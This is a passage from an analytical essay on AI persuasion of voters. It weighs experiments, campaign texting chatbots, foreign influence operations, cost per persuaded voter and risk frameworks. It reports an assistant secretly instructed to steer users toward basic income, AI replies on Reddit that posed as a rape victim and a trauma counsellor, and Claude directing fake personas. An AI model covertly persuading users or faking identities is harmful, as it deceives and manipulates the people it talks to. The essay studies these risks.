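| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
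| Shift in an imaginary yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in SD | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments. The 95% range for the covert effect starts at zero, so the effect is barely statistically significant. On the five-point scale, the covert effect is about as large as the average effect of one campaign ad in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues. Seven weekly surveys during the study showed no significant effect and no clear sign that one was building up.

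### Few openings, and little effect when they came

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the argument. After five weeks, only a third had seen the assistant mention basic income. They then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the share had risen to 60%, but the assistant had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

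Low exposure explains only part of the result. With the covert instruction, the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side rose by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this increase gives 0.068 SD among the people the argument reached, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of participants with the most expected openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger.

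A passing remark in a conversation about something else is a weak form of persuasion. The timing of the survey also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions straight after it, whereas some had heard the covert arguments weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered a chance to raise the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, nearly three times the overall figure. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the difference in effect suggests that some of the persuasion had faded.

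An earlier test on the same platform shows that covert persuasion can work better when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media, after secretly telling it either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer significant. A hidden bias may therefore matter more when someone asks a chatbot how to vote than when they ask for help with a budget.

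Some users seem to have noticed the covert arguments. People whose assistant made them were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to feel that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (differences of 0.11 to 0.13 SD). Their trust in the platform and the number of messages they sent did not change significantly. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also risk losing users. Outside auditors could also find the bias by asking the chatbot the same questions over time.

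The experiment may overstate or understate the models' persuasive effect. Basic income was an easy subject, and the payments and suggested topics probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. But the instruction was restrained, the researchers did not train the models to persuade, four weeks is a short time to build trust, and participants knew they might come across persuasive information. Velez and colleagues point out that even a shift this small could matter in a close election.

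The experiment tests covert persuasion, not tailoring. Participants in all three groups could give the assistant their preferences, and no group had a covert persuader without access to them. The 0.034 SD figure therefore includes any effect of knowing users' preferences, but the experiment can't isolate that effect.

### Covert replies on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich compared AI messages written with and without personal data on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. For four months from November 2024, the researchers ran accounts that replied to 1,061 posts without revealing that an AI had written the replies. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract from 2025, gives results for 478 of these posts, leaving out those that later disappeared.

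| Reply | What the model had to work with | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | The post and the author's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with training on past replies that had won a delta | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

For the personalized replies, another language model inferred the post author's traits from their last 100 posts and comments. The success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than without personalization, or 7% in relative terms. With about 160 posts in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly eight points either way, so the result is consistent with personal data having no benefit or a large one.

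Even the generic replies responded to the author's reasoning, so the comparison measures what demographic traits add once a persuader has read someone's argument, which may be very little. In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, personal data also added little to what a chatbot could learn from the exchange.

The comparison with humans is less informative than it looks, because anyone can post a quick reply on Reddit, whereas the researchers' system wrote 16 drafts for each post and had a model choose the best. The community-aligned replies, which came from a model trained to imitate successful human replies, did only about half as well as the generic ones. Such imitation may limit a model that can already argue better than most people.

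The study drew condemnation because the researchers experimented on people who had not agreed to take part, and because the AI used false identities. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) gives examples in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and according to the abstract, a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. After the backlash, the researchers abandoned the study and never published it in full.

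The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. Someone may award a delta because they trust a person who seems to have lived through the problem, and the abstract gives no separate success rate for replies that used a false identity. Claiming a false identity is clearly manipulative, but it requires no data about the reader.

### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* explains that a human usually writes the first message and the AI takes over when someone replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns load the chatbots with approved material. It also reports that the chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. So a chatbot can tailor its replies during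 the conversation and collect data the campaign can use for targeting later.

Most voters who were texted by these chatbots never replied. Vector Political, a company that sells them, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. It had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of people responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long.

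An hour is far longer than the nine-minute conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a chatbot might have a considerable effect on those few hundred people. But they chose to talk about politics with a campaign's chatbot, so they may already have firm opinions. In Wisconsin, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text 1.1 million people before a state Supreme Court election. Thousands chatted with it, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but nobody can tell whether the assistant helped, because the group didn't withhold texts from a random set of voters for comparison.

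AI outreach may also damage a campaign's reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. Some read that they would talk to a human campaigner, and others to an AI chatbot. In both countries, people judged the chatbot worse on five of six measures. For example, they rated it more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale and thought less of the organisation behind it.

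Respondents' willingness to take part, the sixth measure, hardly differed between the human and the chatbot. People may therefore disapprove of AI outreach and still answer it. However, the study measured reactions to a description, and real voters might not realise they are talking to an AI unless the campaign tells them. NPR reports that California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose the use of AI in the first message.

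Few voters bring up the election with chatbots themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. It found that 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, or roughly one conversation for every two participants over eight weeks. A popular chatbot would still have many such conversations, and people asking for advice may be unusually open to it.

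In the AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), most American political consultants still used AI for internal tasks, such as drafting proposals and summarising research. Some Republican campaigns used Aaru, a service that simulates groups of voters with AI to predict how they will respond to an ad, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). If its predictions are accurate, Aaru would make it cheaper to find the best single message as well as to choose messages for particular groups.

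### Influence operations

Governments that secretly try to sway foreign voters have fewer scruples than most campaigns, so they may be quicker to combine personal profiles with AI. The most detailed evidence is about 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University analysed them, and the university has since released them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

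According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, GoLaxy collected millions of social media posts, built psychological profiles from them, and used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run fake accounts suited to each target. The documents include files on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denied the claims. Axios could not verify the documents, which had not been released when it published *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

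These files show an interest in profiling people, but having a file on a senator doesn't show that anyone changed the senator's mind. Iain Thomson reported in The Register that GoLaxy claimed to have "already produced certain political effects". The company was describing its own product and, like Cambridge Analytica, had good reason to exaggerate.

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) gives a more modest picture of what GoLaxy could do. Researchers found that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. The fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing. GoLaxy also had trouble creating fake Facebook personas and was short of money. To avoid detection, it had to run each persona from a single device with a stable internet address and consistent hours, which made expansion harder. Ohlberg expects generative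 AI to ease some of these problems, particularly the shortage of staff who write foreign languages well.

AI companies' reports on misuse describe operations that reached real people, but they contain little evidence of persuasion. Infosecurity Magazine describes a campaign, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude decided when more than 100 fake personas should like, share or comment on posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. The operators tailored these personas to one target, but the influencer already held the views they wanted to spread.

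OpenAI grades covert influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far content spreads between platforms and into real audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places an operation built around a fake research institute at the lower end of Category Three. The operation's posts typically got few views, although its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put a group of accounts linked to China in Category One, which means their posts stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider audience. The scale doesn't measure changes of opinion, so a widely shared post could score highly without persuading anyone.

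In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI concluded that AI-written content did not seem to be the decisive factor in how much engagement the operations got. The popularity of the accounts that posted it probably mattered more. One romance scam combined new AI tools with targeted social media ads, which scammers could already buy, and the ads appeared to be a key driver of engagement.

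### Missing effects as evidence

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be getting visible results. Influence operations have mostly failed to attract an audience, and few voters answered the campaign chatbots. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms, with Republicans spending about 90% of it. Republicans did badly, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli reasons that if AI ads had won over many voters late in the race, the Republicans should have beaten their polls.

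The polling comparison is weak evidence. Someone persuaded in September would give their new opinion to a pollster in October, so polls could only miss changes that came very late. Polls can also be several points off because they reach the wrong people or misjudge who will vote. Suppose AI ads gained the Republicans half a point in the final days. Without the ads, the polls would have underestimated the Democrats by 4.5 points instead of 4, and nobody could have detected the ads' effect from the result.

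The Republicans' defeat has the same problem, since they might have lost by more without the ads. Aggarwal and colleagues withheld ads at random and still could barely detect an effect on turnout. An election result is a far less sensitive test because it depends on the economy, the candidates and much else. An AI-generated ad may also show everyone the same video, in which case its failure would not be evidence against tailoring or chatbots.

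Tadepalli's evidence on influence operations comes largely from those that AI companies caught. Of the first five that OpenAI reported in 2024, none scored above Category Two, and many replied to their own posts because nobody else did. More skilful operators might avoid detection or use models they can run on their own computers. Tadepalli also asks whether readers have seen AI change anyone's mind online, but successful covert persuasion would be hard to see. Still, the lack of visible cases is not evidence that it is happening.

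AI outreach is also new. Convos, another company that sells AI texting to campaigns, told NPR that it had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by the summer of 2026. Campaigns may get better at using the chatbots, or voters may tire of them. Jessica Alter, co-founder of an organisation that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that overuse had already ruined political texting and that AI should not be used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

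The lack of observed effects is still evidence against the most dramatic claims. If AI were moving most voters by 20 points, as the open conversation about basic income moved participants, somebody would probably have noticed. But this argument can't distinguish a gain of one point from no gain, or separate the effect of tailoring from that of everything else a campaign does. There is better support for Tadepalli's explanation that experiments guarantee participants' attention, while real persuaders have to win it. Eight days after Tadepalli's post, Velez and colleagues published results that measured how rarely openings for persuasion arose.

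In an assessment published in October 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to experiments. Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional persuader, with moderate uncertainty. This is compatible with the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters, because Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include winning attention, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe. Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what AI can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can test. On this view, the Reddit study is more realistic because the AI lied, as a malicious persuader would.

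Tadepalli and Linch therefore disagree less about the evidence than about what counts as persuasive ability. Tadepalli treats AI as a superb debater that few people will listen to, while Linch counts getting people to listen as part of the skill. Part of that skill may have little to do with the model, since an AI company or a social media platform already has people's attention. Tadepalli leaves aside the possibility that an AI in control of a platform could manipulate what it recommends. A campaign that texts strangers must first get a reply, so a better profile of the voter helps only if it makes the voter more likely to answer.

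## Cost, reach and an estimate of the added effect

Even if a tailored message works no better than a generic one, AI could give campaigns more power by making persuasion cheaper. A campaign that pays half as much to persuade each voter can persuade twice as many on the same budget. But a campaign has to pay both to produce a message and to get people to look at it, and language models mostly reduce the cost of production.

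### What a conversation costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary ads. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026. They point out that a voter must receive a message before accepting it, but that most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance.

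To measure acceptance, the researchers ran two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 people. In the first, either a chatbot or a three-minute video of a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Each raised the share of people who agreed by nearly 16 percentage points, and the increase was 7 points five weeks later. The second experiment compared a newer chatbot with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. The ad did better on transgender rights, and the differences on immigration and the minimum wage were not significant. Averaged over the three issues, chatbots and ads changed the share of supporters by the same amount.

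The chatbot's side of a conversation cost about five cents. Human persuaders cost far more. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary participants £12 an hour and professional canvassers £140 an hour, or roughly £3 to £33 per 14-minute conversation.

### From cost per person to cost per persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one voter by dividing the cost of reaching a person by the chance that the message has a lasting effect. For ads, they assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents per view, based on what campaign staff said they had paid in 2024. They also assumed that an ad seen outside a survey has only 1% of its survey effect, so a lasting effect of 5 points shrinks to 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000. At five cents per view, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

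For chatbots, the researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

- They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram ads inviting people to chat. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot.
- They ran similar ads offering a $1 gift card. The ads and gift cards cost $264.35, and 102 people wrote at least once.
- They worked out the price of hiring people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

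| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta ads | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives a range of $48 to $75 for the published version. The paper uses a lasting effect of 5 points, although its appendix shows about 7. Using 7 would lower all four costs by nearly 30% but leave the comparison unchanged.

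A "persuaded voter" here means one more person who supports a policy weeks later. That person may not vote, or may not choose a candidate based on this issue.

The language model costs five cents per chatbot conversation with someone from Meta's platforms, less than 2% of the conversation's total cost. The rest is spent on getting that person to take part. A free model would hardly change the totals, so further savings would have to come from cheaper recruitment or more persuasive conversations.

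### The assumptions behind the chatbots' advantage

The comparison depends mostly on how much of the survey effect remains in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain if people saw the video as a YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer for ads but assumed chatbots keep their full effect.

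With the median answer, persuading a voter would cost about $7 with ads instead of $100, and chatbots would cost roughly seven to ten times as much as ads. Google's price estimates, $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, would make ads even cheaper. If ads do cost $100 per persuaded voter, chatbots are cheaper only if they keep at least half to three-quarters of their survey effect, depending on how the campaign finds people.

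They may not keep that much. The researchers noticed that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta's platforms. When they offered $1, 59% of the people who opened the chat wrote nothing. The $53 estimate counts everyone who wrote at least once. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least twice raises the cost to $73.

Some evidence supports the low estimate for ads, though. The simulations by Hewitt and colleagues used $200 per vote for television ads, and field experiments have often found no effect on votes. Votes are harder to change than opinions about college fees, so this evidence doesn't show that the median expert was wrong, but it suggests that $7 per vote is too low.

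Newer models might also change the comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2025 on 12,988 people. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign ad by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an ad tested in the earlier study.

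The chatbots' lead over the ads grew mainly because the estimates for the ads fell. The earlier chatbot had already moved people by 20.3 points on immigration and 12.5 on the minimum wage. Whether the larger lead supports the researchers' conclusion that progress in AI has made chatbots substantially more persuasive depends on why the ad estimates fell. If the newer sample was harder to persuade, the chatbots did improve, since their effect stayed about the same. If the ad estimates fell for another reason, such as a weaker ad, there may have been little progress. In either case, the cost per voter persuaded by a chatbot stays about the same, because it depends on the chatbot's own effect and not on its lead over an ad.

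### Why ads are easier to scale

A campaign can buy nearly as many ad views as it can afford, but it can only have conversations with people who are willing to talk. YouTube estimated that a month of ads would reach 42 million people. If one in 2,000 were persuaded, that would be 21,000 people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500, or one in 20.

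Meta's platforms have far more users, but few of them want to chat about politics. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 wrote to the chatbot at least twice. Chen and colleagues calculate that at this rate, reaching 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would lead to 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people.

That is more than the 21,000 from YouTube, so it isn't obvious from these numbers alone that ads scale better. But the YouTube figure covers one month and uses the lowest expert estimate. With the median estimate, the same month of ads would persuade 294,000 people. The Meta figure assumes that half the country would respond as readily as the first few thousand people, whom Meta's system had probably chosen because they were likely to click. The ads also came from a university, which people may trust more than a campaign.

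The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same point about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. The number of people who see a message therefore usually matters more to its total effect than how persuasive it is.

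### A worked estimate

The effect of a chatbot campaign on everyone it contacts can be estimated as

average shift across the list = share reached × share who engage × average shift among those who engage

Suppose the tram campaign has a list of 100,000 voters and its first text reaches all of them. If 1.7% reply, as in one American campaign, the chatbot has 1,700 conversations. If these people move as much as participants did in the experiments with champion debaters, they shift by about 13 points. The average shift across the list is then 1.7% of 13, or about 0.22 points.

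In the largest study, personal data collected beforehand added 0.43 points per conversation. Averaged over everyone texted, that is 1.7% of 0.43, or about 0.007 points, which is about 3% of the total effect. One extra reply for every 1,800 people texted would add as much.

These are points on a 100-point attitude scale, not votes. The reply rate comes from American voters who received an unsolicited text, but both shifts come from British participants who had agreed to a conversation. The 0.43 points were also measured with older models.

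The estimate depends most on the reply rate. At the 5% to 10% that Vector Political reported to NPR, the total would be 0.65 to 1.3 points, and personal data would add 0.02 to 0.04. But many replies don't lead to a conversation. If only a fifth of the people who reply have a real one, the original estimate falls to about 0.04 points, including less than 0.002 from personal data. If the effect of a conversation fades to 1.9 points, as it did in the debating experiments after five to ten months, the original estimate falls to 0.03 points across the list.

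### Compared with other kinds of campaign

The 0.007 points measure the gain over the same chatbot without personal data. The table shows how much better AI tailoring does than three other options a campaign might consider, where researchers have tested this directly.

| Alternative to AI tailoring | Gain per person who engages, in points | Gain across the list if 1.7% engage | Closest evidence |
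|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI text | −1.4 (about −3.6 to +1) | −0.02 (about −0.06 to +0.02) | GPT-4's tailored and generic messages in one survey experiment |
| Best tested single message | No direct trial | No direct trial | Choosing among human-made ads had a 70% larger effect on single issues, but no advantage across issues |
| Conventional microtargeting | No direct trial | No direct trial | Chatbots matched or beat campaign ads, but the ads weren't targeted |

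The first row compares two written messages, as Hackenburg and Margetts did. A chatbot is more persuasive than a written message, but a written message can work without a reply. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points. If 3.6% of the list read such a message to the end, its total effect would equal that of a chatbot that 1.7% answered.

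As an optimistic guess for the second row, AI tailoring might make a six-point message 70% more effective than the best single message, which would move each reader by an extra 4.2 points. If 1.7% of the list read it, the gain averaged over the whole list would be about 0.07 points, ten times the gain from giving a chatbot personal data. Nobody has shown that a language model can achieve this without test results to learn from.

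Conventional microtargeting is the hardest alternative to assess because campaigns use it together with AI. In the Wisconsin court race, for example, the group behind the AI assistant targeted voters identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. A fair trial would take a list of such voters and randomly assign them to either conventionally microtargeted ads or an AI campaign with the same budget. It would then survey everyone on the list, including those who ignored the campaign.

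### What could make the effect larger

Small campaigns may gain the most from cheap writing. A $15,000 video is a minor expense for a Senate campaign with $5 million, but it would use up most of a $20,000 budget for a town council race. *Tailored Truths* (2025) argues that cheap AI persuasion would let many more groups try to influence council and district attorney elections. Only about 15% of voters turn out for council elections, so a few dozen votes can decide one. But low turnout also means most of the people a campaign persuades won't vote, unless the campaign uses past voting records to contact those who usually do.

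Some long-shot candidates already use chatbots to reach voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign had chatbots text voters. For a campaign with too few volunteers to call people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation. In that case, the gain per conversation is the full 13 points rather than 0.43.

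The same applies to *new languages*. The head of the AI texting company Convos told NPR that its bots reply within 30 seconds in any language. Suppose a fifth of the tram campaign's list speaks only languages that nobody on the staff knows. If they replied and responded like everyone else, reaching them would add 0.044 points across the list, six times what prior personal data adds.

*Repeated contact* is harder to assess. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a short article or video can influence people for up to a week, but concluded that detecting whether such effects build up would require an unrealistic number of participants. Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up over eight weeks, but this was a weak test because many participants never heard the argument.

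Sending more texts might also bring more replies. If each text had an independent 1.7% chance of an answer, ten texts would get a reply from almost 16% of the list. The real share would probably be lower, because someone who ignored nine texts is likely to ignore the tenth.

*Better data* would matter little through tailoring unless the improvement were very large. Even if it added ten times as much per conversation, or 4.3 points, the gain across the list would be only 0.07 points. The campaign would gain more by using the data to find people who are likely to reply. Doubling the reply rate would add 0.22 points, but that is targeting, which campaigns could do long before language models.

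Averages may also hide a small group of vulnerable people. An average gain of 0.43 points could come entirely from 2% of people who each moved by over 20 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was similar across many groups, but they didn't test whether personal data makes a few people much easier to manipulate. An election campaign would gain little from such a small group, but a fraudster could make a living from it, so a low average is less reassuring about fraud than about elections.

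### What could make it smaller

The estimate assumes that only one side uses AI. Rival campaigns can buy the same tools and cancel out much of the gain. According to NPR, experts say Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats, which could give them a temporary advantage.

The effects might not cancel out exactly. In a second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had four newer chatbots argue against people's existing views. The chatbots raised support for the two liberal policies by 17 to 26 points among opponents, but raised opposition by only 8 to 12 points among supporters. AI may argue better for liberal policies, or those opponents may just have been easier to persuade.

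Fatigue could reduce both replies and persuasion. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and feels "super, super annoyed". If AI makes texting cheaper, voters will probably get more texts and answer fewer of them. Repeated messages can also reduce support among the people a campaign is trying to win over. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly read messages about climate change. People who were already sceptical of scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less supportive of climate policies, while people who trusted scientists became more supportive.

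Once people are talking to a chatbot, disclosing that it is an AI seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was Nicole, a teacher from El Paso. The two versions were equally persuasive, both immediately afterwards and five weeks later. Hedrih notes, however, that participants may have trusted the AI more because they met it in a scientific study. Voters may be warier of an AI that works for a candidate.

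Disclosure could matter more before the conversation starts, by deterring people from replying. New Jersey may soon join the states that require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. If disclosure deterred one in ten of the people who would have replied, the tram campaign would lose 0.022 points across its list, about three times what it gains from knowing its voters in advance.

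## Should existing technology be the baseline in risk assessment?

A company deciding whether to release a chatbot can estimate how much harm people will do with it. Or it can subtract the harm they would have done anyway, with ordinary ads, phone calls and older software. What remains is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the number of people a persuader reaches, times the chance of harm to each, times how bad the harm is. An absolute standard is based only on the expected harm with the system. By that standard, a chatbot that helps fraudsters rob a thousand people is dangerous even if the same fraudsters used to rob a thousand people by email. Its marginal risk, meaning the expected harm it adds beyond existing technology, would be zero.

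### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of misuse of open models, which anyone can download. The steps also suit AI-tailored manipulation. Suppose a group opposed to the tram line wants to scare anxious residents with the false story about ambulances stuck in traffic.

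1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst specifies who would do what, and with what resources. A residents' group with $5,000 and a chatbot is a different threat from a foreign intelligence agency.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* Without a language model, the group could still buy targeted ads that tell everyone the same lie.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Platforms can reject a false ad and journalists can expose it, but a private chat gives them less to find.
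4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* The analyst compares what the group could achieve with and without AI, given those defences. The best figure for tailoring is the 0.43 points that personal data added to a conversation, but nobody has measured this for scare stories aimed at anxious people.
5. *Consider new defences.* A state can require campaigns to disclose their chatbots, for example, and residents can ask another chatbot to check a claim.
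6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* These include how many residents would reply and how quickly the models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show an increased risk from open models, not that the studies were wrong.

They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from language models in hacking to be low, because hackers had automated tools for finding software flaws long before these models, and defenders can use the models too. But they considered the marginal risk from open image models considerable, since these had made it much easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent, and defending against this seemed hard. Both judgements date from early 2024 and may change as models improve.

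### How AI companies treat manipulation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tests most closely for dangerous abilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A harm is net new if the same attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. OpenAI therefore assesses added risk against a fairly fixed baseline.

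AI persuasion might pass the net-new test even though manipulation is old, because no small campaign in 2021 could hold a million private conversations at five cents each. OpenAI nevertheless dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it believes persuasion does not meet the criteria. The company mentions its definition of severe harm but does not say which criterion persuasion fails. It now relies on other measures, such as investigating misuse and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

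An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that this seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the framework's first version set an absolute threshold, which a model would reach if it could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. A model could do considerable harm while falling far short of that threshold, but the threshold at least committed OpenAI to checking models against it.

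In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, although it still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It defines three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for misuse after release. OpenAI therefore has no published threshold for manipulation, either absolute or marginal.

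Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. In a footnote, the company defines "additional" as relative to "a baseline without generative AI". The baseline therefore includes targeted ads and human persuaders but not earlier chatbots.

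Once a model has crossed the threshold, DeepMind uses a second baseline, the capabilities of other public models, to help decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, DeepMind treats the risk added by its own model as probably low. Unlike the baseline without generative AI, which stays fixed, this one rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

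The company's manipulation study, described in Google DeepMind (2026), uses yet another comparison. Its "non-AI baseline" was the set of information cards that Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group. Comparing a chatbot with these cards can't show whether it manipulates people more than a targeted ad does. DeepMind also makes most of these judgements itself, and one critic, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that outsiders have little means of holding it to account.

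### What EU rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code's definition of this risk includes "significantly enhancing" the ability to persuade, deceive or individually target people, particularly in long exchanges and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

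The code combines marginal and absolute standards. The word "enhancing" implies a comparison with what persuaders could do before. The Act also defines systemic risk as "specific to" the abilities of the most advanced models, so a harm that any ad agency could cause might not qualify. But a developer may release a model only after determining that each risk, and the overall risk, is "acceptable" with a safety margin. That is closer to an absolute standard, because a risk that existing ads already pose might still be unacceptable. However, developers write and justify their own criteria, so a company could still argue for using existing technology as the baseline.

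Developers also have to define measurable tiers for manipulation, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public document is a summary of what it prepared under the code, so the full version may contain more tiers.

The code explicitly uses a marginal standard in two places. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers don't have to follow the security rules for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, and they can skip outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

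The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) wants the list of risks to name concrete threats, such as AI-generated personalised political ads that discourage people from voting. Naming them would help with the first of the six steps, since "harmful manipulation" is so broad that two developers could assess different things.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI altogether. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions for the ban on manipulative systems, all of which must hold:

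- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
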